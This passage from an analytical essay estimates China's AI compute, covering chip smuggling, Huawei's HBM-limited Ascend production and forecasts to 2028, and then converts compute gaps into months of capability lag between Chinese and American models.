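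The starting level is a bigger problem, because 27,000 B300-equivalents is only 68,000 to 95,000 H100e (at 2.5 to 3.5 H100e per B300), while Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e. The 10 per cent share was plausible for 2024, when China could still buy large numbers of H20s and smugglers were handling less powerful chips. But by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had supplied more than 60 per cent as much compute as all other sources of Chinese-owned chips combined.

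If smuggling stayed at its 2025 level, it would bring in 137,000 to 192,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. The amount above the forecast's 27,000 would replace about 60 to 95 per cent of the compute from the licensed H200s that did not arrive. China's stock at the end of 2026 could still be close to the range of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e.

Smuggling may not have stayed that high. Epoch AI notes that the authorities recently disrupted several major operations, and that two alleged schemes account for most of the compute in its known cases. Losing even one large operation could therefore sharply reduce smuggling, regardless of legal sales. A forecast needs a separate, wide range for smuggling in 2026, with separate assumptions about enforcement, the number of chips and how powerful they are.

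## Forecasting chip production inside China

Huawei is now the leading source of AI compute in China, so forecasts of the country's compute depend heavily on how many chips Huawei can make. An AI chip consists mainly of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant joins the two. A shortage of either part limits chip production, and US export controls restrict both.

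### Whether dies or memory run out first

Forecasters can calculate output from the scarcer part:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (working stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The forecaster applies separate yields for dies and stacks before this step. Packaging yield then reduces the result whether dies or stacks are scarcer, because a failed package usually wastes everything in it.

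Grunewald's forecast for 2026 applies this to Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two dies and eight memory stacks. It assumes about 9.4 million dies, between 2 and 7 million stacks, and a packaging yield of 70 per cent. The dies would be enough for:

9,400,000 ÷ 2 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3 million chips

The memory would be enough for far fewer:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 175,000 chips

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 613,000 chips

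Even at the top of the memory range, more than 80 per cent of the dies SMIC makes would go unused, so losing three-quarters of them would not change the number of finished chips. Each extra million memory stacks would add almost 90,000 chips, until memory stopped being the limit at about 38 million stacks.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September analysis for SemiAnalysis. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had unlimited memory.

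Prices also suggest that memory is the scarce part. According to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 in September. Chinese chipmakers were buying high-bandwidth memory on the grey market at several times the price foreign buyers paid.

### How many dies SMIC can make

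The number of dies SMIC can make depends on how many wafers it can process. Wafers are the round discs of silicon on which it prints circuits. A standard 30-centimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of the 910C's, which measure 665 square millimetres. If 40 per cent work, in line with the reported yields below 50 per cent, each wafer provides 32 working dies, and making 9.4 million a year takes about 24,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so that output is plausible, although SMIC also uses the same production lines for phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

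Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than the 910C, at about 0.5 H100e compared with the 910C's 0.76. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggests that this apparent step backwards could mean Chinese factories are struggling. Epoch AI notes that Huawei also made the dies much smaller, about 400 square millimetres each, probably to improve yield.

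The benefit can be large. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. If 40 per cent of the larger dies work, the same density of defects gives:

0.40^(400 ÷ 665) ≈ 0.58

About 140 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and about 58 per cent of them would work, so SMIC would get roughly 80 working dies from each wafer instead of 32. Each chip would be a third less powerful, but the wafer would still provide about 1.7 times as much compute. McGuire may still be right about the factories, since shrinking a die helps most when defects are common.

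### The dies from TSMC

Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 did not depend on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. This is the main known case of proxy fabrication. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights, which found that the critical parts of the 910C came from TSMC and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

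Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were the older 910B, which has one die, while 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, which have two. The chips from both years contain about 2 million dies in total. Even after packaging losses, the 2.9 million dies from TSMC could have supplied nearly all of them.

Forecasters should treat these dies as a stockpile that Huawei draws down. Extrapolating from 2024 and 2025 output would assume another purchase of the same size. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by about the middle of 2026. Proxy fabrication raised output greatly while SMIC was still learning to make Ascends and Huawei had plenty of Korean memory. Another front company could obtain more dies in 2026, but as long as memory is the limit, most of them would sit in storage unless the front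 companies also obtained HBM.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a model of Huawei's production that starts with the sources of memory and matches each to the chip that could use it. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same dies, but the 950PR has slower memory and the 950DT has HBM.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
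| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

The last column shows the number of chips multiplied by their ratings of 0.5 and 0.76 H100e. The total is close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e. By the same measure, Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips, which total 23 million H100e. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much compute.

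The stockpile exists because the US government did not require full compliance with its HBM control until the end of December 2024, about four weeks after announcing it. In between, Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the whole stockpile at 13 million. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei, which is 10.4 million. Huawei then used some of it for 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, at a packaging yield of 80 per cent:

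(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The other 150,000 in the table come from memory smuggled in 2025, which let Huawei save part of the stockpile for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile by the end of the year.

The smuggling figures rest on much weaker evidence. Epoch AI takes the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggled HBM, counts anything above their normal sales as smuggling, and divides that excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. If buyers paid three times that price, the same revenue would buy a third as much memory, and the estimate of Huawei's total would fall by about 100,000 H100e.

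In its estimate for Chinese HBM, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will raise production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. But a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so only wafers started by the end of July count towards 2026. If production rises steadily, CXMT will be starting only about 20,000 wafers a month by then. Using the year-end rate for the whole year and ignoring the delay would have made the estimate four times as high.

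Even so, 240,000 chips may be too high an estimate. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa 2026) cites a Reuters report from late October that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If no 950DTs with Chinese HBM appear in 2026, Huawei's total falls to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

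Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's chip numbers. Arámburo, reporting for Reuters on a Financial Times article, wrote in May that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders it already had, and that most orders were for the 950PR. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year, Epoch AI's 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion, slightly more than half of it from the 950PR. This fits the reported orders well, although Huawei may have charged large customers less.

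Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of domestic AI compute production, which would make the national total about 1.1 million H100e.

### Why two forecasts for 2026 differ more than threefold

Grunewald expected Huawei's Ascend chips to supply about 80,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. At 2.5 to 3.5 H100e per B300, that is 200,000 to 280,000 H100e. The inputs give a similar answer. The geometric mean of 2 and 7 million stacks is about 3.7 million, enough for roughly 330,000 910Cs, or 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects 3.5 times as much:

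| Source of memory | Grunewald (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000 | 120,000 |
| Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | not included | 370,000 |
| Slower memory | not included | 380,000 |
| Total | 250,000 | 870,000 |

The two forecasts roughly agree about Chinese HBM. Grunewald's central figure is 330,000 chips, and Epoch AI's is 240,000, well within Grunewald's range. Measured in compute, Grunewald's figure is twice Epoch AI's because it assumes the stronger 910C. The rest of the gap comes from kinds of memory that Grunewald left out and is large enough to replace all the licensed H200s missing from the forecast of China's total acquisitions.

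The 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks, while the 950DT in Epoch AI's model uses four 24-gigabyte stacks. Someone who updated Grunewald's calculation for the new chip but kept eight stacks per chip would estimate half as many chips as the memory allows.

### How Huawei designed around the memory shortage

The largest item in Epoch AI's estimate is the 950PR, a chip that Huawei built to avoid needing HBM. Huawei intends it for reading prompts, which requires much less memory bandwidth than writing answers because a language model processes many words of the prompt at once. The 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei saves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has 4 terabytes per second and suits both training and writing answers.

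Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large amounts. The low bandwidth is evidence for this, as is a purported photograph in which the memory seems too far from the processor to be HBM. According to Reuters, Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own HBM and has not disclosed who makes it. If that description is accurate for the 950PR, Huawei has a source of HBM that neither forecast includes.

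Grunewald's calculation does not allow for a chip like this because it fixes the number of HBM stacks per chip, so a memory shortage can only reduce the number of chips. Huawei responded to the shortage by changing the chip. In 2025, Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for training leading language models with modern methods and for serving them at large scale.

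That dismissal now looks too strong. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and about half the H100's 8-bit processing speed and memory bandwidth, so its rating of 0.5 H100e does not obviously overstate its performance. Customers would still lose some performance because of Huawei's software and from splitting each request between two kinds of chip.

With unlimited HBM, Grunewald's 9.4 million dies would have produced 3.3 million 910Cs, worth about 2.5 million H100e. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI's model gives 120,000 H100e. The memory shortage removes about 2.4 million H100e, and other kinds of memory offset about 32 per cent of that loss. Half of the offset comes from the new 950PR, which Huawei can keep making. Most of the rest comes from the stockpile, which Huawei can't legally replenish.

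A forecaster can allow for this by setting a separate memory limit for each chip and checking that the chips together do not need more dies than SMIC can make. In 2026 they stay within SMIC's capacity. The 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's figure contain 3 million dies, and making them takes about 4 million because some are lost in packaging.

### Output through 2028

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's production of HBM-based chips will depend on Chinese memory and smuggling. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' projection that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei will get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers take more. It also assumes Huawei will get all the HBM from XMC, a memory maker that produces a tenth as much as CXMT.

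With only this memory, Huawei's output would grow about eightfold, from roughly 120,000 H100e in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's would grow from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Huawei's share would double to only about 1 per cent.

Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the compute it combines with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei on Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
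|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The memory gap between Huawei and Nvidia shrinks by a factor of almost seven, but the compute gap only halves because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster. SMIC cannot print circuits as finely as TSMC, so Huawei has to use more silicon in each package to make its chips more powerful. By 2028, more memory would still raise Huawei's output, but each gigabyte would add much less compute for Huawei than for Nvidia.

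The 9-fold figure is also uncertain because Nvidia has not settled the design of its next chips. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, the main Nvidia chip of 2028 in its model, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports listed one terabyte. If Nvidia used a terabyte per chip at the same processing speed, it could make only about a quarter as many chips from its HBM, and the total gap would be roughly 25-fold. That is near the lower end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, which stays above 20-fold.

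Huawei does better in memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM, measured by memory bandwidth, to rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

Smuggled HBM would raise Huawei's output substantially only if the quantity were enormous. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Its output would rise from just under 1 million to about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. The calculation also assumes that SMIC and the packaging plants could handle eleven times as many chips. If they could not, the supply of dies would limit Huawei's output.

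### How earlier forecasts of Huawei's output did

If later estimates are right, the US government badly underestimated Huawei's 2025 production. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* gives the figure as "at or below 200,000". Kessler also warned that China was catching up quickly.

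In late 2025, The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. McGuire used a median scenario and a high scenario with twice as many chips.

| Source | Date | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | at most 200,000 | not given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only |
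| The Japan Times, 910C only | late 2025 | about 300,000 | about 600,000 |
| McGuire, median | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire called the high scenario of 800,000 chips very aggressive and double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many. But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months before McGuire's report. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues gave a figure of that size for 2026, when they expected the foreign memory to have run out.

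Epoch AI's figure only partly corroborates SemiAnalysis's, because it uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of the HBM stockpile and several of its other inputs. Some of the disagreement may also come from differing definitions. Kessler spoke of production capacity, which could exclude chips made with TSMC dies, and the lower press figures cover only the 910C.

Patel and colleagues' forecast was much closer for 2025 than for 2026. They predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, whereas Epoch AI now expects almost twice as many. Huawei had more Korean memory left than they expected, and it released the 950PR.

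Some American officials made the opposite mistake and overestimated Huawei's output. According to press reports cited by the House Select Committee on China, when officials decided to allow H200 sales, they considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to make 430,000. The reports do not explain where the estimates came from, but the die calculation gives 3.3 million if it leaves out the memory constraint.

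McGuire's main conclusion, that Huawei makes only a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia, holds up even though the median scenario was too low by half. Even in the high scenario, Huawei makes only about 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, the average Huawei chip is worth 0.6 H100e and the average Nvidia chip 3.9, so Huawei would need almost 4 million chips to reach 10 per cent of Nvidia's compute.

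The move to weaker chips also kept the share down. Epoch AI expects 50 per cent more chips in 2026 than McGuire's median scenario, but only about 40 per cent more compute, because a higher proportion of them are 950s.

The same error matters much more for estimates of China's compute. An extra 400,000 910Cs equal about 300,000 H100e, almost a fifth of the 1.7 million that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A forecaster who correctly judges that Huawei is far behind Nvidia could therefore still be badly wrong about how much compute Chinese developers have.

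### The case for faster Chinese progress

Forecasters who expect Huawei to do better can point out that the Commerce Department's forecast and McGuire's median scenario were too low for 2025. SemiAnalysis was close for 2025, but its forecast for 2026 was too low. Much of the extra supply came from dies bought through front companies, memory imported before a deadline, and a chip designed for different memory. There may be other sources that no model includes yet.

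The factories are also expanding, with heavy state support. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is building its own chip plants and spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022. These plants would help little while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is short, but they would let Huawei quickly use a large increase in HBM.

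CXMT could provide that increase. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. Wang's *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (2026) says the worldwide memory shortage has greatly increased CXMT's profits, giving it more money to expand into HBM. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024. Patel and colleagues think it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its wafer capacity, once it has converted the production lines.

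If CXMT raised its yield from 25 per cent to SK Hynix's 70 per cent, it would get 2.8 times as many working chips from the same wafers, without new factories. But Popa reports that people who spoke to Reuters said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, so counting CXMT's stacks may overstate their usefulness.

Counting H100e may also understate how well Huawei's machines work together. Huawei planned to ship systems in 2026 that link up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, although data takes longer to travel between distant chips and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the design. Chinese developers could help improve Huawei's software as they use more Ascend chips. But when DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, it went back to Nvidia despite on-site help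 from Huawei's engineers.

Huawei's most ambitious plan is to stack layers of processor circuits, which would make up for SMIC's coarser printing. The first Ascend with this design is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack finer circuits in 2028.

Huawei is still unlikely to match Nvidia by 2030. In Epoch AI's baseline, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM grows eightfold in two years, but it would have to grow about eightyfold to reach 10 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. In a very optimistic scenario, Chinese factories devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. This is a rough estimate that depends on a chip whose specifications are not yet known.

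Faster progress could still greatly increase China's own supply. If CXMT made enough HBM for all of Grunewald's 9.4 million dies, Huawei could produce about 2.5 million H100e a year. That would be 2.5 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but more than all the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

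## From a compute gap to a capability gap

Huawei will probably make less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, but that figure does not measure how far Chinese models trail American ones in capability. To estimate that lag, a forecaster has to convert a compute ratio into months.

### The simplest conversion

Suppose that the leader's compute grows by a constant factor g each year. If the follower is L years behind, the leader had the follower's present compute L years ago:

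leader's compute ÷ g^L = follower's compute

Solving for L gives:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(leader's yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the leader has four times as much compute and doubles it every year, the follower is two years behind.

The formula assumes that capability depends only on compute. For this to hold, two developers with equal compute would need to have equally good algorithms, data and engineers, and to spend the same share of their chips on developing models. The leader's compute must also have grown at a steady rate throughout the lag. Finally, the ratio and the growth rate must describe the same kind of thing, such as companies or countries.

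The follower's own growth does not appear in the formula, because the lag looks back at the leader's past. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level is ln(ratio) ÷ ln(follower's growth factor). Drawing level with a leader that keeps growing takes longer:

years to draw level = ln(ratio) ÷ (ln(follower's growth factor) − ln(leader's growth factor))

For a leader with five times the follower's compute and 3.4-fold yearly growth, the lag is 16 months in every row below:

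| Follower's yearly growth | Time to reach the leader's present level | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 24 months | Never, because the gap widens |
| 3.4-fold | 16 months | Never, because the ratio stays at 5 |
| 5-fold | 12 months | 4.2 years |

A forecast that China is 16 months behind is therefore not a forecast that it will catch up in 16 months.

### Compute concentration in AI 2027

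The numbers in that example come from AI 2027. The AI Futures Project gives the United States five times as much compute as China, and Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year:

ln 5 ÷ ln 3.4 = 1.32 years, or about 16 months

Yet the scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028.

The 16-month lag combines a gap between countries with one company's compute growth, so it is not quite right even as a national figure. Dean gets the 3.4-fold annual growth by multiplying the growth of the world's compute stock (2.25-fold) by the growth of the leading company's share of it (1.5-fold). If the American share of world compute stays constant, American compute grows only 2.25-fold a year and the lag is 24 months.

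But countries do not train models, and what matters more is how much compute one project can use. The AI Futures Project assumes that China will gather 10 per cent of the world's compute in a single national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. China would then concentrate 67 per cent of its compute in one project, against 20 to 27 per cent for the United States:

gap between projects = national gap × (leader's concentration ÷ follower's concentration)

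5 × (20% ÷ 67%) = 1.5

5 × (27% ÷ 67%) = 2

At 3.4-fold annual growth, a 1.5- to 2-fold gap gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, close to the published 3 to 6 months. If China's main effort has Dean's figure of 12 per cent instead of 10, the lag is 2 to 5 months. This is a reconstruction, as the AI Futures Project does not say that it calculated the lag this way. The scenario also includes espionage and automated research, which the formula leaves out.

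The estimated lag depends heavily on how concentrated each country's compute is. In its 2025 post, the AI Futures Project put OpenAI at 5 to 10 per cent of world compute and DeepSeek at barely 1 per cent. That is a 5- to 10-fold gap between projects, or 16 to 23 months in the formula. Without adding any chips, gathering Chinese compute in one place would raise the largest Chinese project from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent of the world total, which is worth 23 months in the formula. The lag falls by less than that, to 4 to 7 months, because the AI Futures Project also expects the leading American company to increase its share.

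The AI Futures Project considers its assumption generous to China because the scenario's merger begins in 2026 and is nearly complete by 2027. In 2026 the leading Chinese models still came from separate companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which suggests that China is concentrating its compute later than the scenario assumed, if at all.

### Algorithmic progress

Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed less than 16 to 23 months behind, partly because algorithms improve quickly and spread. Epoch AI defines software progress as the reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

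Measuring that saving requires a common scale for capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 tests:

score = σ(slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. Researchers fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the scores at once, so they can compare two models that never took the same test. A single number hides some specialisation. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding test than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI uses the same method, in different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

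Compute alone predicts the lag on the index badly. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 145 points in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations, although Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. The compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, so the simple formula puts the Chinese model 20 months behind. But OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 points in April, less than seven months earlier.

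Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means developers can reach a given capability with about a sixth of the compute a year later. Such estimates depend on which models the researcher starts from. GPT-5 outscored xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly an eighth of the compute. That gap reflects how inefficiently Grok 4 used compute to reach its score, rather than an eightfold improvement in a month. A trend line that starts from such models overstates the rate of progress.

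Anthropic's recent figures also point to a large role for algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Dean expected the leading company to finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 40 times as large, by February 2026. Dean had in mind OpenAI, which may use more compute for training than Anthropic does. Still, a forecaster who estimates the size of a training run from a company's chips can be wrong by more than the gap between the two countries.

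### The lag in effective compute

Counting effective compute, which includes gains in algorithmic efficiency, does not change the ratio between two sides with the same algorithms. But the leader's effective compute grows much faster than its chips. With 3.4-fold growth in compute and 6-fold growth in efficiency, it grows about 20-fold a year. A fivefold gap then represents:

ln 5 ÷ ln 20.4 = 0.53 years, or about 6 months

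This assumes that the follower gets every new idea at once. If ideas reach it d years late, and efficiency grows by a factor a each year, the formula becomes:

lag = (ln(compute ratio) + d × ln a) ÷ (ln g + ln a)

The result is a weighted average of two lags. With these growth rates, the lag from the simple formula gets 41 per cent of the weight and the delay in ideas gets 59 per cent.

| Compute gap between projects | Simple formula | Ideas shared at once | Ideas 6 months late | Ideas 12 months late |
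|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4 months | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 7 months | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 5-fold | 16 months | 6 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 23 months | 9 months | 13 months | 16 months |

Including algorithmic progress in the estimate shortens the lag only if new ideas reach the follower faster than its chip supply catches up. A follower with two-thirds of the leader's compute but year-old algorithms is further behind than the simple formula implies. AI 2027's lag of three to six months would fit a Chinese project that receives American ideas about two to five months late.

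### How capability crosses borders without chips

Ideas spread between AI developers mostly by ordinary means. The AI Futures Project points out that developers learn from rivals by reading their published papers, using their models and hiring their researchers. It thinks this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Governments could restrict this flow of ideas, but researchers might resign if they had to work on a secure base without phones.

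Training on a rival's outputs, which developers call distillation, is a more direct method. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This saves compute because the rival's chips have already done much of the computation. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 20 per cent of its compute in 2024 to generate training data. A company that gets such data from a competitor's service is in effect using the competitor's chips, which forecasts based on the company's own chip count leave out.

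Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, accuses Chinese developers of distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities, alongside smuggling and the use of foreign hardware. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. None of these accusations includes an estimate of how many months distillation removes from the lag.

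A developer can distill only models that it can use, so distillation alone cannot put it ahead of its rivals. It must still train its own model after the rival's comes out. Anthropic also notes that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute.

Stealing a finished model's weights, the stored values that make it up, removes most of the lag for a while. If a country that is a year behind steals a three-month-old model, its lag falls to three months, whatever chips it has. But it needs compute to run the model, and with a fifth of the leader's chips it can run roughly a fifth as many copies. It also has to improve the model before the leader pulls further ahead. In AI 2027, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but never fully closes the gap.

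### Why ideas also need compute

An algorithmic idea may help a project less if it has fewer chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves about 10 per cent of the compute in a tiny training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Epoch AI reports real differences of this kind, with 10- to 50-fold gains at large scale from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, a leaked algorithm would help the leader more than the follower, and the table above would understate the lag.

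Chinese developers, however, are large enough to get much of the benefit. DeepSeek's final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, which match the H800's processing speed. Together, those chips could have done the same work in under two hours. The chip shortage affects larger training runs, the service companies can offer users, and the number of experiments they can do.

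The disagreement about algorithms is mainly about how much compute experiments require. If researchers need many chips to test their ideas, export controls slow algorithmic progress as well as training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that controls may be much less effective than policymakers expect if developers can make substantial progress with limited compute.

Some useful ideas have needed very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the main calculations in a language model, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a five-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training run. But the compute used for one successful idea is weak evidence of how many failed ideas a company had to test before finding it.

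The AI Futures Project thinks experiments are a tight bottleneck. In its model of automated research, a 1,000-fold increase in research labour, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely matter.

That conclusion is too strong. If speed rises with a constant power of labour, the power is:

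ln 25 ÷ ln 1,000 = 0.47

Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make progress 1.9 times as fast. Small increases may help more than these figures suggest, because the shortage of compute should slow progress most when labour has grown a thousandfold. The stronger part of the argument is that China may have no such advantage in talent, since American companies recruit from all over the world.

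The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much a compute shortage slows research. Suppose that doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles the speed of research. Speed then scales with compute to the power of 0.53, and a country with equal talent but a fifth of the compute would do research at about 42 per cent of the leader's speed. While the leader's efficiency grew sixfold in a year, the follower's would grow only 2.1-fold, and it would fall about four months further behind every year. The lag has not widened steadily like this since 2023. Either Chinese developers get many of their ideas from abroad or their research depends less on compute than the AI Futures Project thinks.

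Compute may matter more for research in future. Dean expects the leading company to raise the share of its compute that it uses for experiments from 4 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in late 2027, when training runs would take 20 per cent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is then proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth also halves growth in task length. This assumption fits a country that invents its own methods better than one that can copy them.

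### The measured lag between China and the United States

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Newer measurements make slightly different comparisons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). The British government compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on cyber tasks, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Epoch AI made a similar comparison on its index. The most recent figure, from late November, is an upper limit on the Chinese lag in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

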